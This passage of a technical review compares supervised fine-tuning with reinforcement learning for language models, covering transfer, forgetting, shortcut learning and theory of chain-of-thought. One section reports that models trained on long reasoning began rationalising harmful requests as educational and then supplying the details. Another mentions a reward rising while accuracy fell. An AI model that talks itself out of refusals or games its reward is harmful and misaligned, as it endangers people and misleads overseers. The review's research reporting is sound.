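where $r_t$ is a reward for the token and $V_t$ is the value of the text so far, meaning how much reward the model can still expect, with a bonus for keeping its options open. The value terms cancel along a complete reply, apart from the one at the start, so the log probability can itself serve as a reward. Many other rewards would explain the same behaviour equally well.

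Li, Vu and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 100,000 demonstrations, then continued with RL on the same prompts. They rewarded each token by how much its log probability rose between a checkpoint halfway through SFT and the finished SFT model. On three sets of instructions, GPT-4o preferred the resulting models to the SFT models in 55 to 67 per cent of comparisons, so the demonstrations evidently contained usable information that SFT had not extracted. When the team used the raw log probability as the reward instead, the win rate fell to between 40 and 51 per cent, because each extra token lowered the total reward and the models learned to favour short replies.

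In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) expressed inverse soft Q-learning as the SFT loss plus a term that ties each token's probability to the values of the text before and after it. Setting that term to zero gives ordinary SFT. In their tests at Google DeepMind, keeping the term produced small gains in accuracy and more varied replies.

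Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, use the same idea to explain why SFT can move a model too far from its starting point. In their derivation, the term that should limit this movement becomes a constant, so it does not affect the gradient. They suggest using a lower learning rate instead. In one case, this raised a model's win rate after later preference training from 15.6 to 21.5 per cent, though a lower learning rate could help for reasons unrelated to rewards.

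The mathematics is sound, but the inferred reward does not measure correctness. In this framework, every policy that gives each token some probability is optimal for some reward, so it is unsurprising that a reward fits the SFT model. Suppose 70 per cent of demonstrators give the correct answer A, 20 per cent give B, which is also correct, and 10 per cent give the wrong answer C. The implied rewards are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30, which puts B closer to C than to A. The inferred reward measures how typical a reply is of the demonstrators, so RL on that reward still imitates them, although it trains the model on its own text.

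### Where RL gets no signal, or a misleading one

The source of an independent reward depends on the task. For mathematics and code, a program can compare answers or run tests. For an essay or a piece of advice, developers usually train a reward model on human preferences, and its errors become part of the objective.

Even with a perfect scorer, the model learns nothing from a prompt when every reply in the group gets the same score. Each reward then equals the average, so every advantage is zero. This happens whether the replies are all wrong or all right. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time will fail all 16 attempts in 85 per cent of groups. The letter puzzles are an extreme case. The base models got none of them exactly right, so RL with a reward for exact matches would have had almost nothing to reinforce, while SFT could teach one of the models to solve a third of them.

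In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, an engineer's account of training runs on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) recommends getting as far as possible with SFT first, then giving partial credit if the reward is stuck at zero. Partial credit restores differences between the samples' scores, but it also gives the model more ways to earn reward without solving the task. In one of the book's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma fixed rewards with several components by making them depend on a correct answer.

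## Whether supervised fine-tuning generalises less than reinforcement learning

SFT is often said to memorise and RL to generalise. This combines two claims that need separate evidence. The claim about transfer is that RL on mathematics, for example, also makes a model better at science or programming, while SFT does not. The claim about forgetting is that SFT damages abilities the model already had, while RL leaves them intact. A score on an untrained subject reflects both effects, so it is hard to interpret without the score from before training.

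### The original evidence on transfer

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained models on two tasks whose rules they could change. In GeneralPoints, a card game, the model combines the values of four cards into an equation that makes 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In V-IRL, the model navigates city streets, and the rule change switches between compass directions such as "north" and relative ones such as "left".

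RL improved performance under the unfamiliar rules as well as the familiar ones, while SFT helped only with the familiar ones. The same pattern appeared when the images changed. But every RL run started from a fine-tuned model, and without that stage the output format was too unstable for RL to help.

Neither training signal requires the model to use the rule in its instructions. If a jack is always worth 10 in training, a model can match every demonstration, or earn every reward, by always counting it as 10. SFT evidently pushed the model further towards this shortcut than RL did.

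Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, studied the question in more realistic training. They tested more than 20 open reasoning models, all strong at mathematics, on other kinds of reasoning and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Their Transferability Index measures how far a gain in one domain carries over to another. Gains in mathematics carried over in only some of the models. Released models differ in many ways besides the training method, so the team also built a set of 47,000 mathematics problems to compare SFT and RL directly. In that comparison, RL improved general reasoning more than SFT did.

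*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) reused those problems. Its SFT models copied reasoning written by Qwen3-32B, and its RL models learned from their own attempts. The table gives accuracy in per cent on one test each of mathematics, common sense and elementary science.

| Model | MATH500 | CommonsenseQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 26.0 | 20.1 | 78.5 |
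| after SFT | 68.4 | 19.6 | 51.8 |
| after RL | 77.0 | 50.5 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0 | 77.6 | 86.9 |
| after SFT | 69.2 | 30.1 | 79.4 |
| after RL | 71.4 | 76.1 | 90.7 |

The common-sense column shows why the two claims need separating. The 7-billion-parameter model could already answer most of these questions. SFT made it forget most of that ability, while RL left it almost unchanged. The 4-billion-parameter model's rise from 20.1 to 50.5 may only look like transfer. The questions have five options, so the base model scored no better than guessing, and it may have had the knowledge and lacked only the habit of answering in the expected form.

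### Longer training

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that earlier comparisons often stopped SFT too soon. (This is Qihan Ren, not the Ren cited earlier on learning dynamics.) They had Qwen3-32B write long reasoning for 20,480 mathematics problems, kept only replies with correct answers, and fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on those replies.

After one pass through the data, the model showed the familiar result of a large improvement in mathematics, small improvements in science and programming, and worse instruction following. When training ran for eight passes, scores on most of the untrained subjects fell at first, then recovered and overtook the base model's.

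Early in training, replies became very long, and the model kept trying approaches that didn't work. Later replies were shorter and more often correct, so the model seems to have learned to write long replies before it learned to use the extra length well.

Repeating examples improved results even with the batch size and the number of updates fixed. Eight passes through about 2,500 examples gave scores of 61.7 per cent on AIME 2024 and 59.9 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48.0 and 46.8 per cent for one pass through all 20,480. Eight passes through the full set, with batches eight times as large, gave 66.0 and 63.3 per cent.

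Different measures may explain why this seems to contradict O'Neill and colleagues, who found new examples more useful than repeated ones. They measured the loss on held-out demonstrations, which penalises overconfidence about wording, whereas Ren and colleagues counted correct answers. Long reasoning is also harder to fit than an ordinary reply, so one pass may leave the model undertrained.

Training can still be too aggressive. Sixteen passes did no harm when the learning rate declined as usual. With a constant learning rate twice as high, scores fell even in mathematics, and replies grew longer again.

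### What the demonstrations contain

Ren and colleagues also compared four datasets of about 20,000 examples each. The first was the set with long reasoning. The second kept the same problems and final step-by-step solutions but removed the reasoning before them. The third paired the same problems with human-written solutions from the public collection NuminaMath. These solutions are short and sometimes skip steps. The fourth contained no general mathematics, only long reasoning about Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Results for the 14-billion-parameter model, in per cent, were as follows.

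| Training data | AIME 2024 | Programming | Science | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Reasoning removed | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

All four models had the same loss function and training schedule, yet their programming scores range from 20.4 to 55.1. Training on NuminaMath made the model worse at everything in the table, including mathematics. Several studies that report poor generalisation from SFT used this dataset, including Wu and colleagues' work on Dynamic Fine-Tuning. Some of the weakness they attribute to the SFT loss may therefore come from the solutions in NuminaMath.

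The most surprising result comes from Countdown, a game that requires only basic arithmetic. Training on it nearly tripled the model's score on competition mathematics and also improved its performance in programming and science. Ren and colleagues conclude that the model learned procedures, such as trying an approach, checking it and backtracking, that it could use on other tasks.

Alternatively, the model may already have had these procedures, and the demonstrations only made it use them. Recent base models have often been trained on reasoning traces before SFT begins. The results for other models fit either explanation. After training on Countdown, InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker base model, improved only from 53.7 to 54.5 per cent on MATH500. Among Qwen3 models trained on the long mathematical reasoning, the 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, the 8- and 4-billion models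 improved less, and the 1.7-billion model gained little or got worse. The small models also kept writing very long replies, as if they had copied the length of the reasoning but not its content.

In a comparison using the same base model, problems and number of updates, SFT on long reasoning beat GRPO on all five reasoning tests. Results on general abilities were mixed. The researchers acknowledge that this does not establish that SFT is better, because the two methods used different amounts of compute and GRPO is sensitive to its settings. SFT also had the advantage of training on a larger model's solutions, while GRPO had to find its own.

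### Better reasoning and weaker refusals

The same training that improved reasoning made the models less safe. Ren and colleagues measured how often each model complied with harmful requests from the HEx-PHI test. Compliance rose substantially in all three models they trained on demonstrations with long reasoning, but it rose much less when they removed the reasoning from those demonstrations.

The base models often gave brief refusals. After SFT on long reasoning, a model might begin with a warning, write that the request could be for educational purposes, and then supply the harmful details with caveats. A rule-based detector found such rationalising in 67.3 per cent of replies, compared with 31.0 per cent after training without the reasoning and 6.3 per cent in the base model.

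Ren and colleagues suggest that this is transfer too. In their view, the model learns persistence in the face of obstacles from the mathematical reasoning, and for a harmful request the obstacle is its tendency to refuse. The comparison rules out the mathematical content as the main cause, because both datasets contain the same problems and solutions. But removing the reasoning also removes most of the text, so the model trained without it may have changed less because it had far fewer tokens to learn from.

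### Giving SFT as much data as RL

Most comparisons give SFT and RL the same prompts, but RL samples several replies to each. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, equalised the number of replies. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, an RL method, on 17,391 mathematics problems with eight attempts at each. This raised the model's average score on twelve tests outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8.

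They then built SFT datasets from two sources, the larger model Qwen3-14B and the RL-trained model itself. The smaller datasets contain one correct reply for each problem that the source could solve. The larger datasets include wrong replies and match RL's total of about 138,000. The table gives averages on the same twelve tests.

| Source of the replies | One correct reply per problem | As many replies as RL |
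|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture tested | 40.1 | 44.4 |

The best small mixture took 70 per cent of its replies from the RL-trained model, and the best large one took 90 per cent. The evidence supports a tie between the best mixture and RL. The large mixture averaged 44.4 and RL 43.8, but each average has a standard error of about 0.4, which excludes variation between training runs because Hou and colleagues ran each only once. On a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL 42.5.

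Two of the twelve tests, MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+, also distort the comparison at the smaller data size. MMLU-Pro offers up to ten options per question, so guessing should get about 10 per cent right, but the model trained on Qwen3-14B's replies scored 1.1 per cent on it and 0.8 per cent on MMLU-Pro+. Lost knowledge can't explain scores so far below chance, so the marking program probably failed to find an answer in most replies. These two tests account for about 70 per cent of the gap between that model and RL. On the other ten, RL averages 44.7, SFT on Qwen3-14B's replies 41.7, and the 70 per cent mixture 44.5.

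Wrong answers made up 71 per cent of the large datasets, and SFT trained the model to reproduce them like any others. Adding them still improved general reasoning. Hou and colleagues had two other models grade the steps in a sample of these replies. One judged 91 per cent to be correct or mostly correct, and the other 82 per cent. A reply that goes wrong at the end can still contain hundreds of useful tokens. Replacing about 10,000 wrong replies with correct ones made no clear difference.

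The researchers think more data helps because it includes rarer ways of solving problems. They had a model label the methods in each reply and found 138, including modular arithmetic and proof by contradiction. In the RL-trained model's data, eight replies per problem covered 132 methods, while one reply per problem covered 101. When they removed the rarer methods from the training data, the fine-tuned model used those methods less on MMLU-Pro, and its correct answers involving them fell from 108 to 40.

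Variety mattered more than the amount of computation here. Several passes through a smaller set of replies gave lower scores outside mathematics than one pass through the full set. Ren and colleagues found that repetition worked better than a single pass, but their single pass covered only 20,480 examples. Perhaps a model has to train long enough to absorb the reasoning before more variety helps.

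Hou and colleagues support their account with a proof about a one-layer transformer that can solve each question by any of $K$ methods. On problems that require one particular method, SFT succeeds reliably if at least a $1/\log K$ share of the demonstrations use it, and at most half the time if the share is $1/K$ or less. RL learns every method equally well, but this result assumes that the starting model has no preference among the methods. Real models have preferences, and RL can strengthen them until the rarer correct answer almost disappears, as in the earlier example with answers A and B.

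### How much each method forgets

The evidence on forgetting is more consistent. Shenfeld and colleagues used both SFT and RL to train language models with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They tried dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping older abilities. RL learned the new tasks with almost no loss elsewhere. SFT reached similar scores only when older abilities declined, most steeply in mathematics.

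Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained the SFT models to copy correct replies from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows each method's gain on the trained task and its average loss on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss means performance on those other tasks improved slightly.

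| Model and trained task | SFT gain | SFT loss | RL gain | RL loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

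SFT taught instruction following better than RL did, but it damaged other abilities, including ordinary conversation. After SFT on the game Countdown, the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of chat replies, fell from 41.6 per cent to zero. After RL on the same game, it was 42.0 per cent. The zero score suggests that the SFT model had largely stopped writing normal replies.

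These models were already instruction-tuned, whereas Ren and colleagues started from base models. An instruction-tuned model has more abilities that further training could weaken, which may be one reason the two lines of research give such different impressions of SFT.

### Two explanations for forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model. They measure this distance as the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, averaged over the original model's replies to prompts from the new task. A developer can compute it without testing any of the model's old abilities.

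They tested this in a small network that they could train to completion. The network first learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. They then trained it only on the digits, with a new task in which any even digit was a correct answer for an even digit, and any odd digit for an odd one. SFT used one arbitrary set of correct labels, while RL rewarded any correct answer. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on the clothes.

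A single curve relating forgetting to KL divergence fitted both methods and accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting (an $R^2$ of 0.96). When the team averaged the divergence over the trained model's replies instead, the $R^2$ was 0.93. Curves based on the size of the change in the weights fitted much less well, with an $R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.58 depending on how the team measured the change. The relationship with KL divergence is still strong in the language models, but the $R^2$ of 0.71 leaves more of the variation unexplained.

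Because the network was small, Shenfeld and colleagues could also calculate the labels that would give perfect accuracy with the least possible movement from the original network. SFT on these ideal labels caused less forgetting than RL, so the cross-entropy loss does not cause forgetting by itself. For real language tasks, though, nobody knows the ideal labels.

Chen and colleagues attributed RL's low forgetting to on-policy data, meaning replies sampled from the model as it trains. When they removed GRPO's KL penalty, forgetting stayed low in nearly every case. When they replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, an older and simpler RL method, the model learned less but also forgot little. Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment with negative examples also supported this explanation.

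Chen and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with bell curves. If the model is a single curve over its old knowledge, the curve has to move away from that knowledge to cover a new task, and RL's form of KL divergence loses slightly more of the old knowledge than SFT's. If the model has two curves, one can stay over the old knowledge while the other moves to the new task. RL's form does this with almost no loss, but SFT's form also draws probability away from the old curve. If the new task is far enough away, RL also causes forgetting.

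The two explanations conflict over models that learn from their own earlier replies. Chen and colleagues sampled replies from the starting model once, kept the correct ones and ran SFT on them. Under Shenfeld and colleagues' theory, forgetting should be slight, because this filtered distribution is the closest one to the starting model that contains only correct replies. Forgetting was severe, but the trained models had not stayed near that distribution. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on general knowledge, the KL divergence from the starting model was 39.3 after this kind of SFT and 4.1 after RL. The model had probably overfitted to the particular replies in the sample. When the team drew a new sample before every pass through the data, the models forgot little or nothing and still learned the task.

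So distance does explain part of this case, and fresh samples are one way to keep the distance small. Other results don't fit that explanation. A small Qwen model moved three times as far when it copied the larger model's replies as when it copied its own, yet forgot slightly less. Across all of Chen and colleagues' models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. Pooling the tasks makes a strong correlation harder to get. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, SFT on Countdown produced divergences at least 20 times as large as SFT on general knowledge did, yet caused less forgetting. KL divergence seems useful for comparing training runs on one task, but less useful for predicting how much forgetting a new task will cause.

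### Changes inside the models

Shi and colleagues looked for the difference in the networks' internal activity. They used sparse crosscoders, which break down the activations of several models into a shared list of features, or recurring patterns, and show how strongly each model uses each feature. The original and trained models had most features in common. SFT added many that the original model hardly used and dropped some that it did use, while RL made fewer and milder changes.

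This fits the evidence on forgetting, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the training objective. The SFT models trained on another model's writing, with a learning rate 50 times that of RL. Either difference could produce more new features.

Shi and colleagues also report that SFT's most distinctive features stabilised early, while RL's kept changing. This finding is less secure because each checkpoint had its own crosscoder, and they warn that features from separately trained crosscoders need not correspond.

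Their most ambitious claim is that a few features control generalisation: 50 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 16 in the larger one. They tested this on questions that the RL model got right and the original model got wrong. Switching the features off made the RL models fail on 14 to 46 per cent of these questions. Amplifying the same features in the original models made them answer 12 to 56 per cent correctly.

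The choice of questions makes these results look stronger than they are. The RL model starts at 100 per cent and the original at zero, so any disturbance can only lower the first score and raise the second. Random answers to four-option questions would be right 25 per cent of the time. The largest effects go well beyond what random answers would produce, but several do not.

### Copying a model that RL has trained

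All three groups that used SFT to copy replies from an RL-trained model found that it came close to RL, which suggests that the SFT loss is not responsible for the forgetting and the poor transfer. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment, SFT matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, SFT on replies collected during an RL run learned slightly less than RL and forgot slightly more. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, SFT scored 43.7 outside mathematics, against RL's 43.8.

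Most of the measured difference between the methods therefore comes from the data, particularly who wrote the replies and how many different ones the model sees. The objective matters indirectly, because RL generates suitable replies during training, whereas SFT needs someone to supply them.

Ninety per cent of Hou and colleagues' best dataset came from a model already trained with RL, which weakens their result as a defence of SFT. SFT copied behaviour learned through RL, as it did in the large second round of DeepSeek-R1's training. When all the replies came from Qwen3-14B, SFT was about 7 points behind even with the full-sized dataset.

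Ren and colleagues provide better evidence that SFT can transfer well even when the student hasn't first been trained with RL, since their demonstrations came from a separate, larger model. But that model, Qwen3-32B, is itself a reasoning model, so RL probably helped shape the demonstrations too. The only human-written solutions, from NuminaMath, gave the worst results. Those solutions were also short and incomplete, so we can't tell from the comparison whether they did worse because people wrote them or because they were poor. Separating the two explanations would take thousands of long, careful solutions in which people wrote down their false starts and checks as well as the final argument.

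## What a model learns from answers without any reasoning

In answer-only training, each demonstration pairs a question with a final answer, and the model has to give that answer straight away. This training leaves out even the step-by-step summary that remained when Ren and colleagues removed the long reasoning from their demonstrations.

If a sound calculation and a crude cue give the same answers to the training questions, they get the same loss, and the model tends to learn whichever is easier.

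### A sum with a shortcut

Suppose each question contains three statements, such as a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, and asks for the value of the last variable. Working through these gives a = 8, b = 5 and c = 9. A shortcut that ignores the variables and adds or subtracts each number according to the sign in its statement gives 6 + 2 − 3 + 4, which is also 9.

If the second statement is instead b = 3 − a, the correct values become b = −5 and c = −1, but the shortcut still gives 9. Only questions with a variable after a minus sign therefore expose the shortcut.

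Suppose there are 23 possible answers, and the shortcut gives the right one for 95 per cent of the training questions. A model that gives every answer equal probability has an average loss of log 23, or 3.14. A model that puts 95 per cent of its probability on the shortcut's answer and spreads the rest evenly has a loss of 0.35, so the shortcut alone achieves 89 per cent of the possible improvement. On most questions, the probability of the correct answer is then only 0.05 below 1, so those questions hardly change the weights. The remaining 5 per cent still push the model towards the real calculation, but a large network may memorise many of them instead. If the training set contains no variables after minus signs, no training question pushes the model towards the real calculation.

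### Networks that do the steps internally

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model on sums of one to five steps. They trained it on answers alone, though from scratch rather than by fine-tuning. The arithmetic was modulo 23 so that each answer was a single token.

In one version, the statements always came in the order of the calculation. The model got 100 per cent of new five-step sums right, 99 per cent of six-step and nearly 90 per cent of seven-step sums, although it had never trained on sums longer than five steps.

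To find out how, the team replaced parts of the network's internal activity with activity recorded on a slightly different question, and measured the effect on the answer. The influence of the first number moved from one statement to the next through successive layers. When the team changed the numbers but kept an intermediate result the same, the replacements had little effect after that result, which suggests that the network was passing the result forward. The model also failed completely when each token could attend only to its own statement, but recovered quickly once it could also attend to the previous one. This is good evidence that the network had learned to calculate step by step without writing out the steps. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) also describes multi-step reasoning emerging inside transformers, again on controlled symbolic data.

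When the team shuffled the statements in the training data, the model learned the shortcut instead. On five-step sums with no variable after a minus sign, it got 92 per cent right. One such variable cut its accuracy to 20 per cent, and four cut it to 3 per cent. (These figures are for test questions in the normal order, but the other orders gave similar results.)

A preference for easy cues can't fully explain this. In the training data, a quarter of the statements after the first subtracted a variable, so the shortcut worked on only about 32 per cent of five-step sums. The real calculation would have given a much lower loss, but the network failed to learn it. Shuffling makes that calculation harder because the network must first find the statement that defines each variable, whereas in ordered sums the value it needs always comes from the previous statement.

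Lin and colleagues also asked several large models from 2024 to answer three-step sums directly. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 30 per cent as more variables came after minus signs. It did better on nine-step sums without such variables than on three-step sums with two of them. These scores are poor evidence about current models, but they show that the weakness was not limited to a small network trained on artificial data.

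### Older experiments on logic and multiplication

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed that a network can learn a shortcut even when it is capable of implementing the correct method. The experiments used BERT, an early language model from Google, and simple logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists some facts about Alice and some rules, such as "if smart and cautious, sad", and the model has to decide whether a further claim follows. The team first set the weights of a 12-layer BERT by hand and showed that it could solve every puzzle needing up to ten steps.

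They then trained BERT on yes-or-no puzzles generated by two programs. One chose the facts and rules at random and worked out what followed. The other first decided which claims were true, then chose facts and rules to match. Either program could produce any puzzle in the set, but with different probabilities. The table gives percentage accuracy by number of reasoning steps. Guessing would score about 50%.

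| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | No steps | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Truth first | 99.8 | 96.0 | 57.3 |
| Truth first | Truth first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Truth first | Rules first | 97.3 | 54.2 | 69.2 |

If a model had learned logic, its accuracy would not depend on which program wrote the puzzle. Training on puzzles from both programs didn't remove this dependence either. The model's accuracy on six-step puzzles was 95.6 per cent when the test puzzles came from the same mixture, but 55.2 per cent when they came from a slightly changed version of the second program.

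One of the cues was the number of rules. Adding rules can make more claims provable but never fewer, so "yes" becomes more likely as the list gets longer. This pattern follows from logic, so it will appear in almost any natural set of puzzles. A developer could balance the data to remove this cue, but the team argues that there are countless others and that removing them all at once is impractical.

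Multiplication has similar cues. In 47 × 83 = 3,901, the last digit depends only on 7 × 3 and the first can be guessed from 4 × 8, but the digits in between need the full calculation. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions with answers. It became almost perfect on new questions of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Even when it got a product wrong, it often got the first and last digits right. Continuing training for the equivalent of 60 passes through the data made no difference to its accuracy on the larger sizes.

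The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations that wrote out the whole calculation. Again, the model was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had seen in training and failed on larger ones. Training a model on the steps evidently doesn't guarantee that it learns a general method.

### Adding written steps

Training on written steps usually helps a model answer questions like those in its training data. In 2021 OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps to solve. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on the 7,500 training problems. The model solved 20.6 per cent of the test problems when trained on full solutions, but only 5.2 per cent when trained on final answers alone.

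In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad", a marked section before the answer. An 8-billion-parameter model evaluated polynomials correctly 50.7 per cent of the time with a scratchpad and 31.8 per cent without one. A 137-billion-parameter model correctly predicted the output of short artificial programs 41.5 per cent of the time when it wrote out each line's effect and 20 per cent when it answered directly.

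Scratchpads also helped models add numbers longer than those in their training data. Among models trained on sums of up to eight digits, those that learned from answers alone failed completely on nine and ten digits, while those trained with a scratchpad improved steadily as model size increased. This looks more hopeful than the multiplication result, perhaps because long addition repeats one simple operation, and a ten-digit sum needs only a couple more repetitions than an eight-digit one.

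In one exception, Nye and colleagues had only 374 human-written programming tasks to train on, and the model scored 10 per cent with direct answers and 5 per cent with a scratchpad. A scratchpad gives the model much more to learn, including the format, and a small dataset may not be enough for that.

In these comparisons, written steps both provide more feedback during training and give the model more computation when it answers, because each extra token means another pass through the network. Without a scratchpad, a model with a fixed number of layers does the same amount of computation for an easy sum as for a hard one. The experiments therefore can't show how much of the gain comes from seeing the steps in training.

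### How many examples answers alone require

A mathematical model can separate the two effects. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) treat reasoning as a single fixed rule applied $T$ times. Each time, the rule takes the text so far and adds one token, and the last token is the answer. The learner is told $T$, and its training data contains either all the added tokens or only the answer. In both cases, the learner is tested only on the answer.

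The number of examples needed also depends on how varied the candidate rules are. For rules with yes-or-no outputs, the usual measure is the VC dimension $D$, the largest number of inputs on which the candidates can produce every possible combination of outputs. To reach an error rate of $\varepsilon$, leaving out smaller terms, a learner needs at most about

$$\frac{T D}{\varepsilon} \ \text{examples from answers alone,} \qquad \frac{D \log T}{\varepsilon} \ \text{examples with the steps shown.}$$

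A demonstration with $T$ visible steps gives the model $T$ examples of the same rule being applied, while a yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit of information.

For some sets of rules, the factor of $T$ is unavoidable. With $D = 10$ and $T = 1{,}000$, in some cases any learner with fewer than 5,000 answers has at least an 80 per cent chance of getting a quarter or more of new questions wrong.

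Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) improved both results in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*. They proved that when the steps are shown, the number of examples needed does not have to depend on the number of steps, $T$. With answers alone, the number can grow at almost any rate from constant to linear in $T$, depending on the set of rules being learned. Linear growth is therefore the worst case, and for some multi-step tasks, longer hidden reasoning does not make learning from answers harder.

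Joshi and colleagues also show that if the number of candidates, $N$, is finite, about $\log N$ examples suffice for a fixed error rate, even from answers alone and for any $T$. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has a finite $N$, but $\log N$ is about 11 billion, so the guarantee isn't much use.

Complete independence from $T$ requires an unusual learner. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, achieve it by training several models on random samples of the data and choosing each token by a vote among them. For a single model that fits all the demonstrations, which is closer to what SFT normally produces, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning can still grow with $\log T$. That growth is slow, since going from 10 steps to 10,000 multiplies $\log T$ by only four.

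The steps also have to be informative. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure this by how often the steps distinguish a right rule from a wrong one. If a wrong rule gives a different answer from the right one on 1 per cent of questions, a learner needs about 100 answers to notice. If the written steps differ on half of all questions, two or three demonstrations will usually be enough. If both rules always produce the same steps, the steps don't help the learner tell them apart.

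All these results concern the number of examples needed. They assume that the learner can find a rule that fits the data, however much computation that takes.

### Parity

Parity is the standard example of a task where gradient descent fails to find the rule. The input is a row of bits, and the answer is 1 if a hidden set of positions in the row contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise.

The task is hard because a guess with most of the hidden positions right does no better than one with none right. If the hidden positions are 2, 5 and 9, the parity of positions 2 and 5 matches the answer exactly half the time, and so does the parity of positions 1, 3 and 4. Getting closer to the right set does not detectably raise accuracy, so the gradient gives almost no indication of how to improve the guess. With 50 hidden positions among 100, there are about $10^{29}$ sets to choose from.

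Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove that training only on answers, using slightly imprecise gradients, can't teach a model to compute the parity of a hidden subset of bits in any reasonable number of updates. They then add intermediate steps to the demonstrations. These steps give the parity of each pair of hidden bits, then combine the results in pairs until one is left, which takes seven steps for eight hidden bits. Each step depends on only two earlier tokens. A row of 100 bits has 4,950 possible pairs, and only the right pair predicts a given step in the first round better than chance.

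With teacher forcing, a one-layer transformer learns all of this in a single update. Its design makes this much easier, because a fixed part of the network already computes the parity of two bits, and training only has to find which positions to combine. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) extends the comparison to the parity of all the bits in the row, and its guarantee is again much better with intermediate steps than without.

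The answers contain enough information for ordinary methods of solving linear equations to recover the hidden positions from roughly as many examples as there are bits, so the failure is due to gradient descent. But *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) points out that these methods need clean data. If the answers contain random errors, even the best known algorithm takes almost exponential time. Small errors in the demonstrator's hidden steps can also add up. If each of 50 steps has a 1 per cent chance of flipping the result, the final answer is wrong 32 per cent of the time.

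Steps help only if each is easy enough to learn. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a chain of parities in which nearly every step combines three bits. SFT fails to learn the steps when the number of demonstrations is proportional to the chain's length. RL after SFT also fails, because the model almost never samples a correct solution. Revealing part of the solution during training leaves only two unknown bits to combine, and the model can learn the task.

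### When more steps first make things worse

*How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, November 2026) analyses a simplified attention model that learns to fit a linear equation to data. Each demonstration shows a few steps of gradient descent, and the model learns to predict the next estimate from the data and the current estimate. It then has to continue for more steps than any demonstration contained.

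The trouble arises when each question supplies fewer data points than there are unknowns. With very few demonstrated steps in total, the model makes nearly the same correction every time, and its squared error grows with the square of the number of steps it takes. With more demonstrations, it learns to use its current estimate, but incorrectly, so each step magnifies earlier errors. An error that grows by 10 per cent per step is 117 times as large after 50 steps. With still more demonstrations, the error no longer grows without limit, and eventually the model learns the correct update and can continue well beyond the demonstrated length. In experiments with less simplified attention models, long calculations also got worse before they got better as demonstrations were added.

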